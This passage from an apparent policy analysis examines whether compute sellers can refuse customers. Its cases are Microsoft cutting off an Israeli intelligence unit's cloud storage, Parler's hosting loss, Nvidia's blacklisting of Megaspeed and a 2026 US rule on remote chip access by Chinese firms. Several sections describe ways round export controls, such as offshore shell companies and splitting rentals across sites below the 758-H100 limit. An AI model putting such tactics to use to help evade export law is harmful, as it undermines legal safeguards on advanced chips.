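Microsoft had told Israeli officials the week before, according to a Guardian report relayed in The Times of Israel's *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services after storing surveillance data*. Microsoft also gave the ministry a chance to show that it had followed the rules. But the unit had in effect had seven weeks' warning, since it could tell from the Guardian's first article what was likely to happen. Israeli military officials, who had reason to play down any harm, said that the unit had backed up its data before losing access and that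 the decision did no operational damage.

### Where the recordings went

Soon after the August article, the unit moved as much as 8,000 terabytes of data out of the Dutch data center, and sources told the Guardian that the data might be going to AWS. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered requests for comment, according to Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says*.

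Later accounts do not confirm that the recordings reached Amazon. When Microsoft closed its inquiry in June 2026, its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* said only that the ministry "apparently planned" to use a competing cloud, citing public reporting. A month earlier, Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported estimates that Israeli defence units had moved a significant part of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google, but did not say whether the recordings were included.

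Amazon has neither confirmed nor denied in its published comments that it stores the recordings. In October 2025, responding to a report on its Israeli government contract, a spokesperson said AWS does not discuss customers without their consent or "have visibility into their workloads", according to Globes' *Amazon, Google communicate with Israeli gov't through secret code*. Amazon could be storing the recordings without having checked, although the Guardian had given it good reason to ask. In February 2026, Amazon planned to stop shareholders from voting on a proposal seeking details of its business with Israel's military, as Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Block Investor Vote on AI Services for Israel, DHS* (2026) reported.

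Amazon may also have given up the right to cut off an Israeli government customer as Microsoft did. In 2021 Amazon and Google won Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud services to the Israeli government. A finance ministry lawyer said at the time that the tender did not allow the companies to shut down services or deny them to particular government bodies, according to Data Center Dynamics. The Guardian later reported that these restrictions apply even if Israel breaks the companies' terms of use. The ministry called the newspaper's claims baseless but would not disclose the contract. Microsoft was not part of Nimbus and served the military under a standard commercial contract, which was easier to end.

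This may be the most important detail of the case for AI developers. Before signing, a large customer that can choose among sellers can make them give up the right to refuse it service. OpenAI or Anthropic could ask for a similar clause. Most of their contracts are secret, so outsiders would not know if they already had one.

### How long a replacement takes

Data can move quickly. Over a connection of 100 gigabits per second, 8,000 terabytes takes about a week:

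8,000 × 10^12 bytes × 8 bits / 10^11 bits per second = 640,000 seconds ≈ 7.4 days

An unfinished AI model is far smaller. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) occupies 16 terabytes if each parameter takes up 16 bytes, including the working values that training software keeps for it. Copying it over the same connection takes about 21 minutes. But the developer needs to either copy it before losing access or already have a recent copy elsewhere.

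Finding chips takes much longer. The table compares the two refusals with three purchases of AI computing power in 2026.

| Customer | What it needed | Time to get it |
|---|---|---|
| Parler | Web hosting | 36 days offline |
| Unit 8200 | Storage for up to 8,000 terabytes | No gap, according to Israeli officials |
| Anthropic, from SpaceX | More than 220,000 GPUs | About a month |
| Google, from SpaceX | About 110,000 GPUs | About four months |
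| OpenAI, from TensorWave | 457 megawatts | Two to seven months for the first part, over a year for the rest |

The three purchases suggest a rough range of waiting times for a developer that suddenly needs tens of thousands of linked chips. It might wait a month if a seller has an idle cluster, four to seven months if a suitable site is nearly finished, and more than a year if someone has to build one. But none of the purchases was an emergency replacement, and the times for Google and OpenAI leave out the negotiations before signing.

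In 2026 a wait of several months was probably more likely than one of a few weeks. Oracle's customers were using almost all its GPUs, and even Microsoft turned to AWS for extra capacity for GitHub, its software platform (Hale 2026, *Microsoft forced to turn to AWS to boost GitHub cloud capacity*). GitHub's shortage is only indirect evidence, because GitHub does not need a training cluster. A developer might also have to adapt its software if the replacement chips came from a different designer.

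A wait of four to seven months is longer than the 90 to 100 days OpenAI took to train the original GPT-4. A seller's refusal could therefore delay a frontier developer far more than it delayed Parler, even if the developer found another seller. But a developer that already rents from several companies could move its most important training run to chips it still has and postpone other work. OpenAI, with at least six sellers, could do this much more easily than when Microsoft supplied all its cloud computing.

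### What made refusal possible

Both sellers responded to conduct that was already public. Anyone could read Parler's posts, and the Guardian had described the Israeli system in detail. A dangerous training run might not attract such attention, because outsiders seldom know what a developer is training and the harm would come later. Each seller could also cite a rule that its customer had apparently broken, but the hyperscalers' standard policies contain no comparable rule against training a dangerous model.

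Employees put pressure on Microsoft as well. Protesters disrupted its developer conference in May 2025 and entered Smith's office in August, and Microsoft fired four employees over protests that month, according to The Jerusalem Post. A group of 60 investors also demanded a report on human rights violations involving Microsoft's products, according to Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?*

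IHRB credits the journalists and lawyers with triggering Microsoft's decision, and the order of events supports this. Employees were already protesting when the first review cleared the company, and Microsoft acted within seven weeks of the Guardian's article. Amazon and Google also faced protests over their Israeli contracts, but they fired some of the employees involved and kept supplying the government. The protests alone did not make Microsoft act, though they may have made it harder for the company to ignore the Guardian's evidence.

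Microsoft also had a legal reason to act. It was storing the recordings in Europe, where privacy law exposed it to fines and lawsuits. Keeping the customer meant keeping that risk, which made Microsoft more willing to refuse.

Neither customer brought in much money by a hyperscaler's standards. Parler's bill was probably small, since a small host was able to take it over. Storing the 11,500 terabytes in the Netherlands would have cost Israel $230,000 a month at $20 per terabyte, roughly a normal list price for cloud storage. Anthropic's first lease from SpaceX cost $1.25 billion a month, over 5,000 times as much. The storage estimate leaves out AI services and engineering help, but these would hardly make up the difference.

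Microsoft seems to have lost more than the subscriptions it disabled. Besides the estimated moves to Amazon and Google, the ministry was likely to renew its Microsoft contract on a smaller scale at the end of 2026, according to Globes. A seller that refuses one project may lose the rest of the customer's business, which could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars if the customer is a frontier developer.

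Still, both sellers refused service even though they had competitors, so competition does not prevent every refusal. Smith said Microsoft refused because it does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. But such a principle is much easier to act on when the contract is small, so neither case shows what a seller would do if it risked losing OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Refusals that stay secret

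The best-known disputes over frontier developers, such as those over Sam Altman's firing and Fable 5, did not end in a refusal to supply chips. But a seller may have turned down a training contract on safety grounds elsewhere without outsiders finding out.

Parler's users noticed at once when the site disappeared, and Microsoft announced its decision about the Israeli unit. A refusal before signing would be harder to notice, because the developer has no contract to disclose and no service to lose. The seller could quote a very high price or a late delivery date without mentioning safety. Both companies would have reasons to keep quiet, since the news could alarm the developer's investors and put off the seller's other customers.

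If a seller ended a large existing contract, the news would be more likely to come out. Anthropic's share-offering documents describe its main suppliers, and the Musk trial revealed some of Microsoft's private dealings with OpenAI. But a company could describe ending a contract as a commercial decision.

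## Chinese companies renting Nvidia chips abroad, and the US rule of November 2026

Chinese AI developers train large models, unlike Parler and Unit 8200, and American officials have tried to limit their supply of advanced chips since October 2022. But US law long allowed companies outside China to rent those chips to Chinese customers, so each compute seller could decide for itself whether to serve them until a new rule took effect on November 19, 2026.

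### How renting escaped the export rules

In 2009 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that export rules did not cover computing power supplied over a network. It confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A company in Beijing that could not import 10,000 of Nvidia's best chips could therefore use that many remotely in Malaysia.

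In 2026 the department changed its position on each of the main legal routes to the chips.

| How a Chinese company gets the chips | US position |
|---|---|
| Imports them into China | Needs a licence. Since January 2026 officials have considered Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case instead of presuming a denial |
| Buys them for its own site outside China | In May 2026 the department moved to close a possible loophole |
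| Rents them in someone else's data center | Generally allowed until November 19, 2026 |

The Bureau of Industry and Security made the change for the H200 in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. A loophole may have let companies ship even Nvidia's newest chips to Chinese firms based outside China. The Commerce Department itself created the loophole, which was about a year old, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* (2026).

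The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and it did not restrict renting until November 2026.

### Who rented to Chinese companies

The Information reported in *China's Nvidia Loophole* (2024) that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, was renting Nvidia's best chips from Oracle in the United States. Some smaller American cloud companies had turned down similar business because it seemed to go against the spirit of the export rules.

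Amazon's cloud also had Chinese users. In *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud and its rivals to access high-end US chips, AI* (2024), Reuters examined more than 50 public tenders and found at least 11 Chinese organisations looking for restricted American technology or cloud services. Four named Amazon as the supplier but bought the service through Chinese intermediaries. Amazon said that it complied with US law, which was probably true under the Bureau's interpretation at the time.

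Megaspeed, a neocloud based in Singapore, rents out computing power in South-East Asia, mainly for AI, and became one of Nvidia's largest customers there. Its deals with Nvidia were reportedly worth $12 billion, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). At an assumed $40,000 per chip, including the server, that would buy about 300,000 chips, though Megaspeed may not have received them all and had sites in several countries.

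On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. It also listed Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba that has business ties to Megaspeed, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send either company anything covered by US export rules, and officials will refuse applications by default.

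A company can be listed without proof of wrongdoing. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, the list also covers companies that could become involved in activities against US interests. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes the Commerce Department's stated reason for the listings, a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diverting chips.

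| Claim | Where it stood in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Megaspeed helped smuggle Nvidia chips into China | An allegation. The Justice Department is running a criminal investigation, and no charges are known |
| Megaspeed poses a significant risk of diverting chips | An official finding, which Megaspeed's listing rests on |
| Apex poses the same risk | An official finding, which Alibaba disputes |

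Megaspeed maintains that its business is legitimate. It has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation (PBS News, 2026, *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025 as company conducts internal probe*). Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous" (Liang, 2026, *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*) and said Apex had "never diverted" restricted chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*).

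It was always illegal to smuggle chips into China, but not to rent them to a Chinese company from a site in Malaysia. If Megaspeed only rented chips out in this way, it was doing the same thing as Oracle.

### Did sellers screen their customers?

A few small American companies refused Chinese customers although no law required it. Their refusals had no visible effect on ByteDance, which could rent from Oracle. This fits the argument that the most lenient seller with enough chips determines whether a customer gets them. The refusals also fit the argument about cost, because chips were scarce in 2024 and a small seller that turned ByteDance away could probably find another customer.

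The evidence that business moved to the sellers that asked least is weaker. It is not public whether ByteDance approached the small companies before or after Oracle, or what Oracle asked. A customer that wants thousands of chips has good reasons to choose a large supplier anyway. Chinese companies may also have chosen Malaysia for its cheap land and power.

If one report about Megaspeed is right, some customers went further than looking for a lenient seller. According to a Financial Times report relayed in ChinaTechNews' *Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia as questions swirl about Megaspeed* (2026), customers in China decided that an offshore shell company would help them get around the export controls. Megaspeed then satisfied Nvidia in 2023 that it was a proper customer. Where new sellers can easily enter the market, a customer can set up its own seller and avoid the existing ones, however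 cautious they are, which leaves the new seller's chip supplier as the remaining check.

### Nvidia as a gatekeeper

Nvidia eventually refused to sell to Megaspeed. A joint statement by the Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department gives a timeline. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, 17 months before the government blacklisted the company.

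This is a rare documented refusal of a very large customer. But Nvidia acted only after investigators had asked for its records, and it had other buyers for its chips. Like any chip maker, it could also refuse only later orders, because it could not take back chips it had already sold. A compute seller, by contrast, can switch off a customer's access the same day.

In 2026 Nvidia reportedly tried to control who used its chips after selling them. In July it introduced its AI Compute Partnership, under which it promises to rent capacity in new data centers and guarantees their owners a minimum revenue. It had made $36 billion of these commitments by late August. Nvidia told some of the cloud companies involved that they could lease its GPUs only to customers it approved, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative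 after reported partner backlash*.

Some partners resented Nvidia's interference in their business, and people inside Nvidia worried that antitrust authorities might object. The Journal reported that Nvidia had put some of the deals on hold. Nvidia denied this and said the business model was "still in place and continues to evolve due to high demand". In that statement, Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied that it wanted to approve customers.

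The reported dispute was about commercial control and does not seem to have involved AI safety. Still, the plan shows how a chip maker could impose a condition that competing clouds could not. A neocloud that sets its own safety condition may lose the customer to a competitor. If both neoclouds need Nvidia's chips and Nvidia sets the condition, the customer can't avoid it by switching between them. The revenue guarantee makes the condition harder for a neocloud to refuse, since a young company may need the guarantee to get a loan.

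Nvidia has less power over the sellers that matter most for frontier training. Google and Amazon rent out chips they designed, and Anthropic gets most of its computing power from those two companies. OpenAI has signed up for 2 gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips, and its October 2025 agreement with AMD covers 6 gigawatts of GPUs. Developers would need time to adapt their software to another company's chips, but the largest have already started.

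The arithmetic for competing sellers also applies to chip makers. If Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon each had an independent 80% chance of refusing a developer, the chance that all four would refuse would be 0.8⁴, or 41%, only slightly higher than the 33% for five compute sellers. Nvidia's refusal would be far more effective against a developer whose software runs only on its chips, or against neoclouds such as CoreWeave, which used no other GPUs in 2025.

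A chip maker acting as a gatekeeper also needs to judge customers well, and the Megaspeed case raises doubts about whether Nvidia does. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has confirmed an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed chief executive who is not related to him. He resigned on November 12, 2026 and returned on November 23. It is not known whether the relationship influenced Nvidia's sales, and Nvidia's board has opened an independent investigation. Even without a personal tie, a chip maker earns more by approving a customer than by rejecting one, unless another buyer would take the chips.

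Technical controls on chips would catch some kinds of evasion. Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in 2025, would require advanced chips to be able to verify their location. That could expose a chip smuggled from Singapore to Shenzhen, but it would not show that a customer in Shenzhen was renting a chip in Malaysia. Only the company renting out the chip is likely to know that.

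### Who needs a licence under the new rule

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the fullest account of the November rule's terms. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies. The rule covers customers that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China.

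The rule is based on the chips' performance, regardless of who designed them, so a Chinese developer cannot avoid it by switching from Nvidia to AMD. It also covers later changes of use. If a data center in Thailand buys chips to serve a local bank and later rents them to a Chinese developer above the limit, it needs a licence.

In US export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a company deliberately avoids learning the facts. The rule also requires data centers and chip exporters to do "robust due diligence on their customers", as Johnson quotes it, including on who owns or controls them. Sellers now risk breaking the law if they don't ask about a customer's owners, whereas before November they gained little by asking and risked losing the contract.

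The rule makes an exception for recommendation systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. This helps companies such as ByteDance, but the same chips can train a language model. A seller relying on the exception therefore needs some way to tell what its customer is running, which is harder than checking ownership.

A separate part of the rule requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a higher risk of diversion. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) notes that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this part if the monthly reports are filed. Oracle could therefore equip a site in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor, but it would still need a licence to serve a large Chinese customer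 there.

### How much computing power the limit allows

The limit is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the numbers. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

989 × 16 = 15,824 TPP per chip

12,000,000 / 15,824 ≈ 758 chips

So a data center can rent about 760 H100s to Chinese customers without a licence, or about 300 chips like those that trained GPT-6 Astra, each of which is equal to about 2.5 H100s. At the price per GPU that Anthropic first paid SpaceX, 760 chips would cost roughly $3 million a month, which is very little compared with OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts.

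A training run of 10^26 operations needs about 38,000 H100s for 90 days. At the limit of 758 chips, about a fiftieth as many, the same run would take more than 12 years.

Even with the limit, a Chinese company could rent enough chips without a licence to train a model like DeepSeek's V3, one of the best open models of late 2024, in about five months. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with the same peak speed for this kind of work but slower connections between chips. The same training would take about 153 days on 758 H800s.

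A developer might try to get around the limit by renting just under 758 chips at each of many sites, though it would need 51 sites for a 10^26 run. But the rule adds up the computing power of "linked" data centers, meaning facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Connecting the sites to train one model might make them linked under this definition.

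Hosting is easier to split across sites, because a Chinese developer could put a separate copy of a finished model in each of 51 data centers owned by different companies. The definition does not make clear whether officials would treat those sites as linked because one customer uses them all. Morrison Foerster expects the limit and the method of adding up sites to be key issues in the public comments, which are due by January 19, 2027.

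### Existing customers and the 90 days

Data centers that were already supplying Chinese companies above the limit have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, to get a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". The original GPT-4's training run took about 90 days, so a Chinese developer that already had a large cluster could nearly complete a run of that length before losing access to the cluster.

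The threat works even on sellers that don't care about American opinion, because they need new chips. A seller in Malaysia that cannot buy Nvidia's next generation will soon have little to offer, so breaking the rule to keep one Chinese customer could leave it unable to serve all its others. The Commerce Department has also said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that it could respond with import restrictions or further licence rules.

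As long as large clusters are scarce, many sellers can also comply at little cost, because they may be able to replace a Chinese tenant quickly. Owners of sites built for a single Chinese company have more to lose.

Most claims about the rule's effect on Chinese developers are still forecasts. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all overseas access. If that is right, Moonshot relied heavily on renting chips abroad to keep up. But Chinese companies have an interest in exaggerating the harm when they want the rule changed and playing it down when they want to reassure investors.

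Moonshot's forecast that the time between its releases would double also suggests the effect of every seller refusing at once. No single seller could have caused that delay by turning Moonshot away, as long as others had chips to rent.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The rule controls chips and restricts renting only through that control. It may therefore not cover renting inside the United States, since an American data center that buys American chips exports nothing. ByteDance reportedly had an arrangement of this kind with Oracle. The rule's general language about data centers worldwide may not change this, because its licence requirement applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country.

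The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would address renting directly by adding remote access to the law on export controls. Officials could then require a licence before a foreign customer of concern used controlled chips over a network. As a statute, it would also be harder to undo than the November rule, which narrows an interpretation the Bureau had held since 2009. A later administration could widen that interpretation again.

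The bill would let the government require licences, but officials would still have to decide which customers, chips and amounts of computing power needed one. In early December Congress was also considering stricter chip controls in its annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

### Criticism of enforcement

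Critics ask why the government took so long to act against Megaspeed. In an October 2025 letter, Senator Cotton warned the commerce secretary about chips reaching China through a network of shell companies, and named Megaspeed (Senator Cotton's office, 2025). Officials had been investigating for at least nine months before the letter, and the government blacklisted the company 13 months after it.

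*Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that raised the question of whether Nvidia had interfered in the Commerce Department's investigation of Megaspeed. In August 2025 Nvidia's general counsel emailed the department's agents to say that Jeff Kessler, a senior official there, had given Nvidia permission to contact them about the case. The agents declined to meet the general counsel and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them to keep handling the case according to the rules. Some officials thought the contact could taint the investigation. The Justice Department then asked Commerce to pause its investigation.

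The two departments do not mention the emails in their joint statement. They describe the Justice Department's leading role as the next step after agents visited Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang in June 2025. The two accounts are compatible, and neither establishes that Nvidia's lawyer caused the pause. The departments also say that prosecutors have charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the current administration.

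Senior Democrats in Congress have begun their own inquiry into the administration's dealings with Nvidia, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*. Days before the rule's release, The Information suggested in *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* that it could help the Commerce Department answer its critics. The Bureau of Industry and Security then announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. One policy expert quoted by Stan said they had never seen that before.

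Weak enforcement would lead sellers to compete for Chinese customers again. If officials seldom check who uses a data center in Thailand, a seller that investigates who owns its customers will lose business to one that accepts a shell company's paperwork. American banks took their reporting duties seriously only after a large fine, and no seller can have received a comparable penalty for renting chips to a Chinese customer yet, because the deadline for existing services has not passed.

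### A test of nationality

Whether the rule applies depends on where a customer's parent company has its headquarters, regardless of how the customer tests its models. A Chinese developer that tests carefully needs a licence to rent 1,000 H100s abroad, while an American developer that tests nothing can rent 100,000 without one. The rule is much easier for sellers to follow because they do not have to examine anyone's safety precautions. They can usually identify the parent company's headquarters from company registers and ownership records, although shell companies will sometimes mislead them.

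Officials could use licences to set further conditions, such as letting a Chinese developer rent a large cluster only if an outside auditor tests the finished model. These licences would not cover OpenAI at Abilene or Anthropic at New Carlisle, because the chips there never leave the United States. The government would need a different law to hold those companies to a safety condition through their compute sellers.

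Refusing a whole country's developers also has a drawback. While they rent American chips, the sellers have records of how much computing power they use, and a government could demand some of those records or order the sellers to cut off access. Neither measure works on a developer that moves its training to Chinese-made chips in China.
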